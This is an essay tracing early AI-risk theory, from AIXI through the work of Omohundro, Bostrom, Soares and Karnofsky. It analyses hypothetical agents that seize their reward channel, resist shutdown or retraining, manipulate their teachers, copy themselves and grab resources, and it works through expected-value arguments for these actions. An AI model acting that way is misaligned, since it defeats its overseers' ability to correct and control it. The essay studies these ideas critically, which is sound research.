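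AIXI has the highest possible score, but the measure comes from AIXI's own equations, so the score isn't independent evidence that AIXI is the ideal form of intelligence. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two more problems. The score depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure a program's length. It also depends almost entirely on how an agent does in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a perverse reference machine can make AIXI behave badly, for example by making it expect to lose all future reward if it ever departs from a fixed routine.

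### Taking control of the reward

An agent that maximises reward has no reason to prefer one source of reward to another. It may take control of its reward signal instead of doing the task, which researchers call wireheading. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through implanted wires.

Suppose a reward-maximising agent has 10 steps left and can get a reward of 0.5 per step by doing its assigned work, or 5 in total. It could instead spend two steps without reward trying to seize the reward channel, then give itself 1 for each of the remaining eight. If the attempt fails, its owners switch it off and it gets nothing. If the chance of success is c, the expected reward from trying is 8c, so the agent tries whenever c is above 5/8, or 0.625. With 100 steps left, the assigned work yields 50 and a successful seizure yields 98, so the threshold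 falls to about 0.51.

A longer future lowers the threshold because the two lost steps matter less, but the threshold never falls below 0.5, the ratio of the reward for honest work to the maximum reward. Owners can raise the threshold by rewarding honest work more. At 0.9 a step, ten steps of honest work yield 9, which is more than the agent would get from a seizure that was sure to succeed. Over 100 steps, the agent would still attempt a seizure if it thought its chance of success was above about 0.92. A weak agent with a 5% chance of success keeps working in all these cases and looks perfectly obedient, so its owners can infer very little from its good behaviour about what a more capable version would do.

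An agent that sets its reward to 1 has a strong reason to make it harder for people to interfere, because it has to keep control to go on collecting that reward. It would be useless but harmless if it then sat still, but sitting still would not reduce the risk of someone switching it off. If that risk is 0.1% at each step, the agent can expect to collect a total reward of about 632 over the next 1,000 steps. If it cuts the risk to 0.01%, it can expect about 952.

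Hutter wrote in 2003 that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by manipulating or threatening their human teachers. He regarded this as a problem with any intelligence superior to humans, not a fault in AIXI. He was less worried about an agent tampering directly with a reward meant to serve its own survival. He thought AIXI would probably resist doing so, as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. But the comparison only works if the tampering damages the agent, and an agent that has fixed its reward at 1 may still be able to see, plan and look after itself.

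In January 2005 Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do. He later described it as a machine that would kill its users and seize its reward button. People on LessWrong disagreed about whether Hutter had ever accepted this description. By 2017 the basic point was fairly standard among researchers who studied such agents. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI and its relatives, includes a wireheading example and describes wireheading as almost by definition the most rational course for a reward-maximising agent.

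### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can send it a program that alters what the senses receive. They compared four agents, all variations on AIXI.

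| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to show itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its own input | Yes, to make its input easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about which world it is in | Not consistently, because its own signals tell it nothing about the world |

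They also worked out a threshold for the reinforcement-learning agent. Let P be the probability it assigns to a delusion box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box has an expected reward of at least P, since the reward is 1 if the box exists. Leaving it alone has an expected reward of at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes the maximum reward of 1 in worlds without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P is greater than 1/(2 − r̄), and possibly sooner. If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is about 0.67.

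The result for the goal-seeking agent shows that removing the reward isn't enough. Its goal was a rule about observations, so fake observations satisfied it. Yudkowsky argued similarly that a programmer can easily replace the reward in AIXI's formula with some other function of what the agent senses, but can't make the formula optimise a feature of the outside world. Daniel Dewey's alternative to reward, also from 2011, was meant to deal with this problem.

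The prediction-seeking agent is a planner with a predictor inside it. It blinds itself because it chooses actions that will make its later predictions correct. Solomonoff's method doesn't choose actions, so it would never use the box. A base model in training is closer to Solomonoff's method, so the agent is less of a warning about language models than it might seem.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agents' code, so that an agent could in effect die. In a simple case they considered, the only alternative to the reinforcement-learning agent's own code is a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and gets no reward. Here the agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its code, because it can already get the maximum reward from the box and only has to survive. The agent also keeps its ability to reason and receive information, which a drug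 user may lose, and this difference weakens Hutter's comparison.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for AGI, because it behaves as its designers intended. Such an agent could still be dangerous, since it might subject people to experiments that nobody would agree to. They presented most of their results as informal arguments, not theorems, and their agents, unlike real systems, have unlimited computing power.

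### An agent outside its own world

In Hutter's theory, the agent and its environment are two separate machines that exchange messages, and neither can read the other's memory. The environment can send the agent a low reward, but it can't change how the agent calculates. AIXI considers only computable worlds, and none of them contains AIXI itself because AIXI isn't computable.

A real computer is part of the world and stops if someone unplugs it. LessWrong writers imagined AIXI dropping an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen, because nothing in its model connects that computer with its thinking. Hutter recognised a practical version of the problem, in which a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, too late to learn from the mistake. He thought an autonomous robot would need some built-in ability to survive.

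Yudkowsky had raised a related objection on another mailing list in 2003. He argued that AIXI's inability to reflect on itself would hurt it in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Someone playing against an exact copy of themselves can work out that both will make the same choice, and so decide to cooperate. AIXI can't reason this way because it treats the copy as part of the environment.

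These objections partly conflict with the fear of wireheading. If AIXI can't represent damage to itself, it may well destroy itself before it threatens anyone. But the reward button and the people near it are part of the environment, so AIXI can learn about them. It could be good at seizing the button even if it were bad at protecting its own processor. Engineers who wanted such a machine to last would have to give it some understanding of its own hardware, and it would then have a reason to protect that hardware too.

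### Everitt and Hutter's repair

Everitt and Hutter tried to keep the convenience of reward while removing the agent's incentive to tamper with it. They imagined an agent that gets 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. If it is intelligent enough, it changes its sensors so that they always report 1. To prevent this, they wanted the agent to treat the reward as evidence of its owner's values and to pursue those values.

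This isn't enough by itself, as they show with a small example. The agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that its owner dislikes it losing, which makes a loss worth −1, and a 1/3 chance that its owner likes it losing, which makes a loss worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensors to report a reward of 1. An owner who disliked it losing would never give a reward of 1 for a loss, so the agent becomes certain that its owner likes it losing. It then values the loss at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

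Everitt and Hutter's repair allows an action only if two predictions of the reward agree in every state the action might lead to. One is what the agent's sensor will read, and the other is what an honest reward would be, given the agent's beliefs about its owner. Rigging the sensor makes them disagree. In the example, the rigged sensor is certain to read 1, although the agent thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that its owner would really give that reward. They proved that, under this restriction, the agent judges outcomes by its present beliefs about its owner. It therefore values losing at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 and tries not to lose.

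They also tested the idea in a simulation with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions. The ordinary reward learner always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at 3, the highest reward available. The restricted agent chose only permitted actions, and under most settings all of those actions left the sensor working properly.

The proof covers an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward, so it doesn't yet apply to one that spends many steps gaining control. It also assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor reports accurately, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to guarantee this in a realistic agent. The designers still have to supply a range of possible utility functions and a probability for each, so they can't entirely avoid specifying what people might value.

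### Forecast or yardstick

Hutter sometimes wrote about AIXI as something that engineers might approximate. In 2003 he said that, with reasonable computing time, it "would be a solution of AI". He described a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long that take at most time t per step. Its computing time grows as t × 2^l, and if l is 1,000, 2^l is about 10³⁰¹. He admitted that a direct implementation was possible, at best, in toy environments. One contributor to a mailing list, excerpted on Hutter's website as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, estimated that the approach could be practical for at least human-level AGI on silicon.

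More often, people used AIXI as a standard. Hutter suggested it might serve as "the very definition of" intelligence, from which others could derive more specialised models. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) warns that the Legg–Hutter measure is only a theoretical definition and isn't suitable for testing real agents directly. The *Superintelligence reading group* notes similarly describe Bostrom's ideal agent as a useful measure for judging imperfect ones.

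The work on wireheading makes a claim about what a sufficiently intelligent reward learner would do if someone built one. That claim could be correct even if nobody ever did, and a researcher who thought reward learners were a bad idea had good reason to publish it.

MIRI's writers said fairly directly that they expected something other than a reward maximiser. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before Soares, wrote with Helm in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) that, when discussing an advanced AI's goals, "we do not have in mind today's reinforcement learning agents". They thought such an agent might wirehead, and might never become superintelligent because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. They also called Legg's measure "only a preliminary step", partly because it leaves out goals about the state of the world. They had in mind a machine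 with a utility function that scored states of affairs.

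## The machine with a written-in utility function

Muehlhauser and Helm write about a machine with a utility function, and set existing reinforcement learning agents aside in a footnote. Their machine, if built to make paperclips, succeeds when there are more paperclips, whereas a reinforcement learning agent whose owner wants paperclips succeeds when it receives a high reward.

The footnote is very good evidence of what they expected. Their two reasons for ignoring reward learners, wireheading and the lack of a self-model, are weaker. A machine that has seized its reward may still resist being switched off. The agents of 2012 lacked self-models, but an engineer could build a system that trains on rewards and also learns about its own hardware.

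"Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" shows what could go wrong with a machine that has a written-in utility function. It describes a "Golem Genie" that gives people fifty years to supply a moral theory, then enforces it exactly throughout the universe. If people tell it to minimise human suffering, it finds a painless way to kill everyone. If they tell it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience. The genie has a goal and enough power to achieve it, and receives no reward for doing so.

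### Goals without pleasure or pain

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, expected any real-world AI to have an idea of how the world is and how it should be, and to choose actions that it predicts will lead from one to the other. A mind that wants a wet sponge, but believes that fire makes sponges wet, will set the sponge on fire. Once it learns that water makes sponges wet, it will use water instead, without anyone rewarding or punishing it.

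He distinguished supergoals, which the AI values for themselves, from subgoals, which it values only for what they lead to. In one of his examples, the AI gives taking an action a desirability of 23.75 and not taking it 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to the action is therefore worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If the action's desirability drops to 19, the difference falls to 10.06 and the event is worth about 8.35. The AI's subgoals can thus change from minute to minute while its supergoals stay the same.

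Yudkowsky thought that a general intelligence needed neither pleasure nor pain. If an AI crossing a room gets distracted and trips over a banana peel, it can work out which habits of attention caused the delay and give them a lower priority, because that will help it cross rooms in future. In this design, the AI uses feedback to improve itself, but the feedback doesn't determine what it wants.

Some people objected that any indicator of success would eventually become the machine's real goal. Yudkowsky replied that an AI judges possible futures by its present supergoals. It would therefore see a future in which its goal system had broken down and it was enjoying enormous pleasure as bad, because those supergoals would go unfulfilled. He also asked why the process would stop at the indicator, since if a counter of successes could replace the goal, the AI's *belief* about the counter should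 be able to replace the counter.

This is a good reply if the AI already has a supergoal about the outside world. It doesn't explain how a programmer could give the AI such a goal, which much of the later work was about. Yudkowsky didn't imagine that a goal would be a single line of code, and said it might be a complex of memories and experiences. He warned that his neat diagrams resembled the AI's thoughts only as much as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind. He also wanted the AI to treat its supergoals as uncertain, so that it could recognise that a later version might have better ones.

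### Omohundro's reason to expect a utility function

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine would probably end up with a utility function even if its programmers never gave it one. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he identified several tendencies he expected in advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracted them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is the transcript of a ten-minute version he gave in Memphis in March 2008.

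His argument starts with circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $10 each time to move to a city they prefer. After three moves they are back where they started and $30 poorer. According to a well-known theorem in economics, an agent that nobody can exploit like this must behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

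Competition gradually removes such weaknesses from companies and animals, but only the ones that rivals are already exploiting. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for all of them in advance. It would also expect later versions of itself to make further changes. To keep those changes in line with its present goals, it would have to make the goals explicit and guard them. Otherwise, an arsonist could give a book-loving machine the goal of burning books.

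Omohundro's main example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It resists anyone who tries to unplug it, because it can't play while switched off. It also breaks into other computers to copy itself, and steals resources. If its utility function rewards a larger number in its register of games won, it can increase the number without playing. Omohundro thought this problem would disappear if the function described what the designers wanted to happen in the world. Omohundro also expected almost all systems to protect the parts of themselves that measure utility from corruption.

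The theorem shows that an agent behaves *as if* it had a utility function, a condition that even simple programs meet. A program that sorts any list into alphabetical order behaves as if alphabetical lists had a utility of 1 and all others 0, but it does nothing to stop its owner from deleting it. Omohundro's conclusion that a chess robot would resist being turned off requires an agent whose utility depends on what happens in the world over a long period. He assumes such an agent when he defines an "intelligent system" as something that is trying to accomplish a goal through its actions. He applies his argument to agents of any design, including neural networks and theorem provers, but he doesn't show that every capable program is an agent.

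It's also unclear how much pressure an agent would face to become consistent. Bookmakers can offer someone with inconsistent beliefs a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. But Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, noted that an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such bookmakers, may lose very little by staying inconsistent. It may even gain by avoiding the effort of checking all its beliefs.

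### Any goal, and similar ways to reach it

Bostrom's paper makes two main claims. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. He mentions Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Some philosophers would call this man irrational, but he may still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very unintelligent machine may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine with an urgent desire to be stupid may soon make itself so.

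The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom also made a claim about which are likely, saying that it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand or calculates digits of pi than one with human-like values. That makes sense if programmers write the goal in code, because a short program can calculate pi and nobody has a short program for human welfare. The argument is weaker if the machine gets its goals from training, because a goal that is easy to write down isn't necessarily one the machine is likely to learn.

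The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that agents with a wide range of final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. Bostrom discusses five: continuing to exist, keeping their present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. The idea is close to Omohundro's, but Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because people can have good reasons to do something, such as filling in a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

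An agent with a modest goal may still seek more and more resources. Suppose a machine has a utility of 1 if it has made 32 paperclips and 0 if it hasn't. After making and counting them, it is 99.9% sure that it counted correctly, so its expected utility is 0.999. If a second count would make it 99.99% sure, counting again would raise its expected utility by 0.0009. The gain shrinks with each count, but as long as counting doesn't reduce its utility and no other action would raise it more, the machine keeps counting and looking for resources to help it count. If each count reduced its utility by 0.001, it would stop after the first count.

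Bostrom also mentions cases where the thesis fails. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An agent with reliable expert advice may likewise have little use for more intelligence, and one with powerful rivals may find no resources left to take. The danger is therefore greatest from an agent far more capable than anyone who might oppose it. Neither thesis mentions reward, and both apply just as well to a machine with a written-in goal.

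### Three ways to choose an action

In "Learning What to Value" (2011), Daniel Dewey put a reward maximiser, an agent with a fixed utility function and an agent that learns its utility function into the same mathematical form. Let h be a complete history of everything the agent does and observes, and let P(h | a) be the probability of that history if the agent now takes action a and continues to follow the same rule. The agent picks the action with the highest score, and the designs differ in how they calculate it:

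Reward maximiser: Σ P(h | a) × (total reward in h)

Fixed utility: Σ P(h | a) × U(h)

Value learner: Σ P(h | a) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

The outer sums cover every possible history. The inner sum covers every utility function U in a pool that the designers supply, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one given history h.

Suppose a machine sorts apples in a packing shed. Its owner is equally likely to want them sorted by size or by ripeness, and sends a mark of 1 for each crate sorted the right way. The machine has time for eight crates. It could sort them all by size. It could spend one crate's time on a sample, see how the owner marks it, and then sort seven crates the right way. Or it could rig the marking system to report 100, which leaves time to sort only two crates, by size. The programmers of the fixed-utility machine have guessed that the owner cares about size.

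| Action | Reward maximiser | Fixed utility | Value learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort all eight crates by size | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Test a sample, then sort seven | 7 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Rig the marks, then sort two by size | 100 | 2 | 1 |

The reward maximiser rigs the marks, while the fixed-utility machine ignores them and sorts everything by size, even though there is a 50% chance that its owner wanted something else. The value learner tests a sample because it can learn what to do from an unrigged mark. It would learn nothing from a rigged one, so it gives rigging a score of 1.

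These results depend on details that designers could easily get wrong. Dewey's fixed-utility agent scores histories of its own actions and observations, and has no direct access to the crates. If its utility function counts camera images of sorted crates, the agent can raise its score by putting a photograph in front of the lens, much as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the delusion box. The programmers could give such histories a low score, but only if they thought of the trick first. Tomasik (2014) raised a broader worry, that agents with goals defined through their beliefs about the outside world could also fake their signals. He thought many would avoid doing so, because they didn't know how or because they saw that it would make them less likely to achieve their present goals. He called the argument speculative.

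A value learner's behaviour depends heavily on P(U | h), its rule for learning from evidence. *Value learners & wireheading*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. The right utility function depends on where the customer is, so the drone updates it when it finds out. But the drone scores an action using the utility function that will seem right *after* the action. If the office is easier to reach and the drone can stop the customer from leaving work, it may do so to make its task easier.

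A simple test for some mistakes of this kind is whether an action changes the average of the probabilities the machine could end up with. Before the machine in the shed tests a sample, it gives "size" a probability of 0.5. An unrigged mark will move this to 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the average stays at 0.5. If rigging the marks would move it to 1 every time, the average becomes 1, which means the machine is choosing its own evidence. The chess player that Everitt and Hutter described five years later has this fault, because rigging its sensor makes it certain that its owner likes it to lose.

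The *Superintelligence* reading group on LessWrong debated the difference between reward learners and value learners in early 2015. According to *Superintelligence 21*, the notes for that week, a reward learner whose owner calls its good actions "friendly" might come to care about hearing the word as often as possible. A value learner would treat the word as evidence of something hidden, so tricking its owner into saying it wouldn't help. One participant doubted that the difference would last, because the machine has to learn from labelled examples in either case, and "do whatever makes the owner say 'friendly'" fits every example perfectly. Someone replied that the machine should start with the assumption that the word is caused by the thing it cares about. That would solve the problem only if the designers can build in the assumption, since the examples alone won't teach it. Another reader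 asked why anyone should expect the designers' pool of utility functions to contain an adequate one.

### How Bostrom rated reinforcement learning

Chapter 12 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about value loading, his name for getting the intended goals into a machine. He says the timing is difficult because an unintelligent machine may be unable to represent any value that humans would recognise, while a superintelligent one may resist attempts to change its motives (quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, another set of reading-group notes). He considers eight methods of value loading.

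| Method | How it would work | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit representation | Programmers write the values in code | Human values are too complex to write out |
| Evolutionary selection | A search keeps the designs that behave well | It may find one that passes the test but has the wrong goals |
| Reinforcement learning | Owners reward behaviour they like | A clever machine may wirehead |
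| Associative value accretion | The machine acquires values from experience, as people do | The human mechanism may be hard to copy |
| Motivational scaffolding | Programmers replace simple starting goals once the machine has better concepts | It may resist the replacement |
| Value learning | The machine works out what satisfies a description of the right values | Someone has to supply the description |
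| Emulation modulation | Engineers adjust the motives of copied brains | Brain emulation has to come first |
| Institution design | Many agents check one another | It needs a system with many separate agents |

Bostrom thought reinforcement learning looked unpromising as a way to give a machine values. In his view, a reward learner learns only which situations lead to reward, though this could be mistaken for learning values. Its final goal, if it has one, remains reward, so it will probably wirehead once it understands the world well enough. He assumed that a system trained on reward ends up pursuing reward itself, which later writers disputed.

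At least one person in this small field had proposed such a machine. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and posture, then building an AI that acted to produce more of it. By 2008 he wanted the AI to learn to recognise long-term life satisfaction instead. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard conceded that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy, and cited Hutter and Dewey on the general problem. So AI-risk writers discussed dangerous reward learners partly to dissuade other people from the design.

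Bostrom preferred value learning, though he thought it needed much more research. He also saw a difficulty with comparing machines to people, because people acquire new values throughout their lives and rarely try to stop this. He suggested that they rarely try partly because they aren't well described as utility maximisers. Readers of the notes were asked why an AI should be enough like a utility maximiser to behave differently. Some suggested that people would stop their values changing if they reliably could, or that people underestimate how much their values will change. Those answers are plausible, but they don't show that a trained machine would be more consistent than a person.

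### Soares and the diamond maker

By 2015 MIRI's researchers had largely given up on specifying human values by hand. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compared the task to recognising cats in video. Writing a rule that picks out every cat is extremely hard, but engineers can train a system on examples. He hoped a machine could learn what to value in a similar way. He rejected using a reward signal because of wireheading.

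Soares used Hibbard's proposal to explain why simple goals go wrong. Suppose the machine's goal is to make as many smiling, human-shaped objects as possible, and it has 7,000 kg of material. It could support 100 people at 70 kg each, or make 70,000 smiling dolls at 100 g each. Its goal contains nothing about size or moral worth, so it makes the dolls. If programmers forbid dolls, it looks for the next most efficient way to get a high count, such as stimulating the pleasure centres of people's brains. Soares quoted the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that when a goal depends on only some features of the world, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extremes.

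He also gave a real case from 2002, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used simulated evolution to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillating signal. The resulting circuit scored well on their test in a way they hadn't thought of, by using the tracks on its board as a crude radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby machines.

Training on examples brings further problems. In an old and possibly invented story, researchers trained a program to find tanks hidden in woods. They had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one, and the program had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. A machine that learns values could make the same kind of mistake. If all its examples of good outcomes contain happy people and none of its bad ones contain happy-looking dolls, the examples would not teach it to prefer people to dolls.

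Soares explained in more detail why it is hard to connect the goal of making diamond to a machine's model of the world. In his example, programmers using an atomic model of physics label each outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write code that finds atoms in the machine's model. The machine then discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. It replaces its model with a better one that has no basic objects called atoms, so the code no longer finds any carbon.

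The machine may keep acting when this happens. Suppose it gives the new model a probability of 99.99% and the old one 0.01%. The code counts zero diamond under the new model whatever the machine does, so only the old model affects its choices. If one action would produce two diamonds under the old model and another would produce three, the second has the higher expected utility, 0.0003 compared with 0.0002. The machine will therefore base all its choices on a theory it considers almost certainly false. A person would see at once that a nucleus with six protons is what the programmers meant by carbon, but Soares didn't know how to make a machine recognise this reliably.

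The machine might also resist further training. If it currently gives a high score to a world full of smiling dolls, it can predict that more training data would lower that score and lead it to make fewer dolls. That outcome is bad by its present standards, so it has a reason to remove the part of itself that learns. Bostrom made this point about agents keeping their present goals. Soares wrote that nobody had a complete proposal for preventing this behaviour.

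### The objection that nobody knew how to do this

Critics could reasonably object that nobody knew how to build the machine these writers worried about. No one could write a utility function for human welfare or train a system to hold one reliably. MIRI's researchers agreed. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) called the problem "extremely unsolved" and said that nobody had proposed a full solution, even in principle. Existing AI was also too weak to show most of the difficulties he expected, so researchers couldn't test their ideas on it.

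He thought this was a reason to start early. A machine can't work out which outcomes to prefer just from knowing how the world works, so someone has to supply that information, and a powerful machine will act on whatever it is given. He imagined a system that learns from pictures of smiling people labelled as good. While it is weak, it makes people smile, and its builders conclude their method works. When it becomes powerful enough, it covers the universe in tiny smiley faces. So a method could pass every test its builders were able to run and still fail later.

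This reply explains why it would be bad to build a powerful machine with the wrong goal. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because Soares's example suggests that nobody could deliberately build a diamond maximiser either. If programmers can't give a machine a goal about the real world, they can't easily give it a bad one. MIRI therefore needed something like Omohundro's argument that a capable system would acquire *some* stable goal about the world, even if its builders didn't know how to choose it. That was a prediction about how learning systems would develop, and in 2015 there was very little evidence for or against it.

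Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made nearly the opposite objection. As *Superintelligence 20* quotes him, he thought that understanding human ethics was one of the easier problems in AI. Bostrom's superintelligence was supposed to be a master manipulator, and it could hardly manipulate people without knowing what they consider moral. Davis suggested choosing some admirable dead people and telling the AI not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. It would know about them from their biographies on the web.

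Readers in the group objected that the AI might rewrite the biographies, or that future moral questions would be too different from any those people had faced. MIRI's more basic answer was that understanding an instruction doesn't make a machine want to follow it. Soares compared the machine to people, who use contraceptives even though they know natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to children. The comparison shows that a mind can understand the process that produced it without sharing that process's "purpose". But programmers can explain what they want to a machine and check whether it has understood, and evolution had no way to do either. People argued about this again in 2023, when language models had become good at answering moral questions.

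Some of the doubts came from inside MIRI. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, complained that none of the proposals for value learning included a satisfactory definition of human values. He didn't think a utility function was a good model of them. In one experiment, children pointed at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and received the other one. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five treats even though they understood the rule. A machine that inferred their preferences only from their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

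A utility function also doesn't explain how people extend their values to new situations. American law traditionally said that landowners owned the space above their land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. To predict that decision, a machine would need the reasons people had cared about owning land, which a list of their past preferences doesn't contain.

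Sotala based his own definition of human values on reinforcement learning. He suggested that they are concepts the brain forms from situations in which it has previously received rewards, and that people then value those situations for their own sake. As support, he cited DeepMind's Atari player, whose network represented game positions of similar value in similar ways even when they looked different on screen.

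## Oracles and tools: machines that only answer

Nobody had a satisfactory way to give a machine human values, so people often suggested building an oracle, which wouldn't need them because it would only answer questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits Bostrom with the name.

An oracle has several advantages over a machine that acts. Suppose a hospital can afford only one of two drugs. A machine that orders the drugs itself needs a goal, and if its programmers describe "healthy patients" badly, it may order something terrible. An oracle only has to predict how many patients would recover on each drug. The doctors can then weigh recovery against side effects using their own values, try the advice on a few patients first, and ignore an answer that seems absurd. A good oracle might also help researchers work out how to build a safe agent.

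In an early objection to this, quoted in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15*, Yudkowsky argued that even an oracle needs goals to decide how to think, because it must choose what to learn and pick one good answer from an enormous number of possible ones. This is a reason to expect that answering hard questions takes a lot of well-directed computation, but it doesn't follow that the machine must care what happens after it answers. Bostrom gives the pocket calculator as an example of a narrow oracle with superhuman ability. It picks the right product of two four-digit numbers out of nearly 100 million possibilities without having any goals concerning its user.

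### When an answer is also an action

Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the main early paper on oracles, *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They treated an oracle as an agent whose only actions are its answers. People act on its answers, so an oracle with a goal may choose an answer for its effects rather than its truth.

An oracle could do harm even if its only goal were to make correct predictions. Suppose it gets 1 point for correctly predicting whether a bank will fail this year and 0 for a mistake. If it predicts that the bank will survive, it has a 90% chance of being right. If it predicts failure, frightened customers withdraw their money and the bank has a 95% chance of failing. Predicting failure earns more points on average, 0.95 rather than 0.9, so the oracle predicts failure and ruins a bank that would probably have survived.

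"Thinking Inside the Box" (2012) considers several ways to control an oracle, including physical confinement, limits on which questions people may ask, and changes to the oracle's motives. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

Armstrong later explained why he modelled oracles this way in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), written with O'Rourke. They deliberately assumed the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent machine that maximises reward and gets the most by escaping human control. They reasoned that a design that is safe in the hardest case should be safe in easier ones. They also said it wasn't clear how best to model powerful AIs. Their model therefore tells us little about what they expected engineers to build.

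### Karnofsky's case for tools

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in the LessWrong post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) why GiveWell didn't plan to recommend the institute, later renamed MIRI. One of his main complaints was that the institute seemed to assume any AGI would be an agent. He proposed that it could be a tool, like Google Maps, which scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best. The driver can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

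Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, based on a fixed set of data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and other actions that would score well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can leave out the instruction to act.

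Karnofsky also distinguished a tool from an oracle as the institute understood it. That oracle was either a hostile agent that people had locked up or an agent carefully designed to want to help. A tool has no wishes, and although it may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone on purpose.

People had raised three objections with him:

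- Some thought AGI would come from a program rewriting itself, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky replied that engineers could use a tool in such a process and stop it after a set number of rounds.
- Others pointed out that collecting data is itself a kind of action. He answered that the tool could work with the data it had and, if more would help, recommend how to get it.
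- Finally, someone might build an agent anyway to gain power over competitors. Karnofsky said that anyone so reckless was unlikely to use the institute's safety theory either.

The last reply is more a criticism of the institute's plans than a defence of tools, because the reckless builder's agent would be just as dangerous.

Muehlhauser read a draft of the post. He thought some of Karnofsky's complaints were wrong, but accepted that the institute had not published a clear answer to the one about tools.

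He also wrote that practically all software could run as a tool, so a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". This is good evidence that at least one prominent participant in the debate didn't expect an agent. But he didn't describe a text predictor, since his tool searches through actions to find the one that does best on P. His example of IBM's Watson, which had won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before, is closer. Watson could list its best answers with a score beside each, rather as a language model gives each possible next word a probability.

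### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered a few weeks later in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He said a tool would need most of the same difficult parts as an agent. It would have to understand what its user wanted, model the world, find a good plan and explain it. He also suggested that researchers who had learned how agents go wrong would be useful to anyone building a tool.

Karnofsky had sketched a planning program in a 2011 conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). The program goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome of each and reports the best action. Yudkowsky objected that checking every action is impossible for hard problems. Everyone knows exactly what each turn of a Rubik's Cube does, yet it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position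 in 20 or fewer. A real planner must take shortcuts, so the plan it reports depends partly on which plans are easy for it to find.

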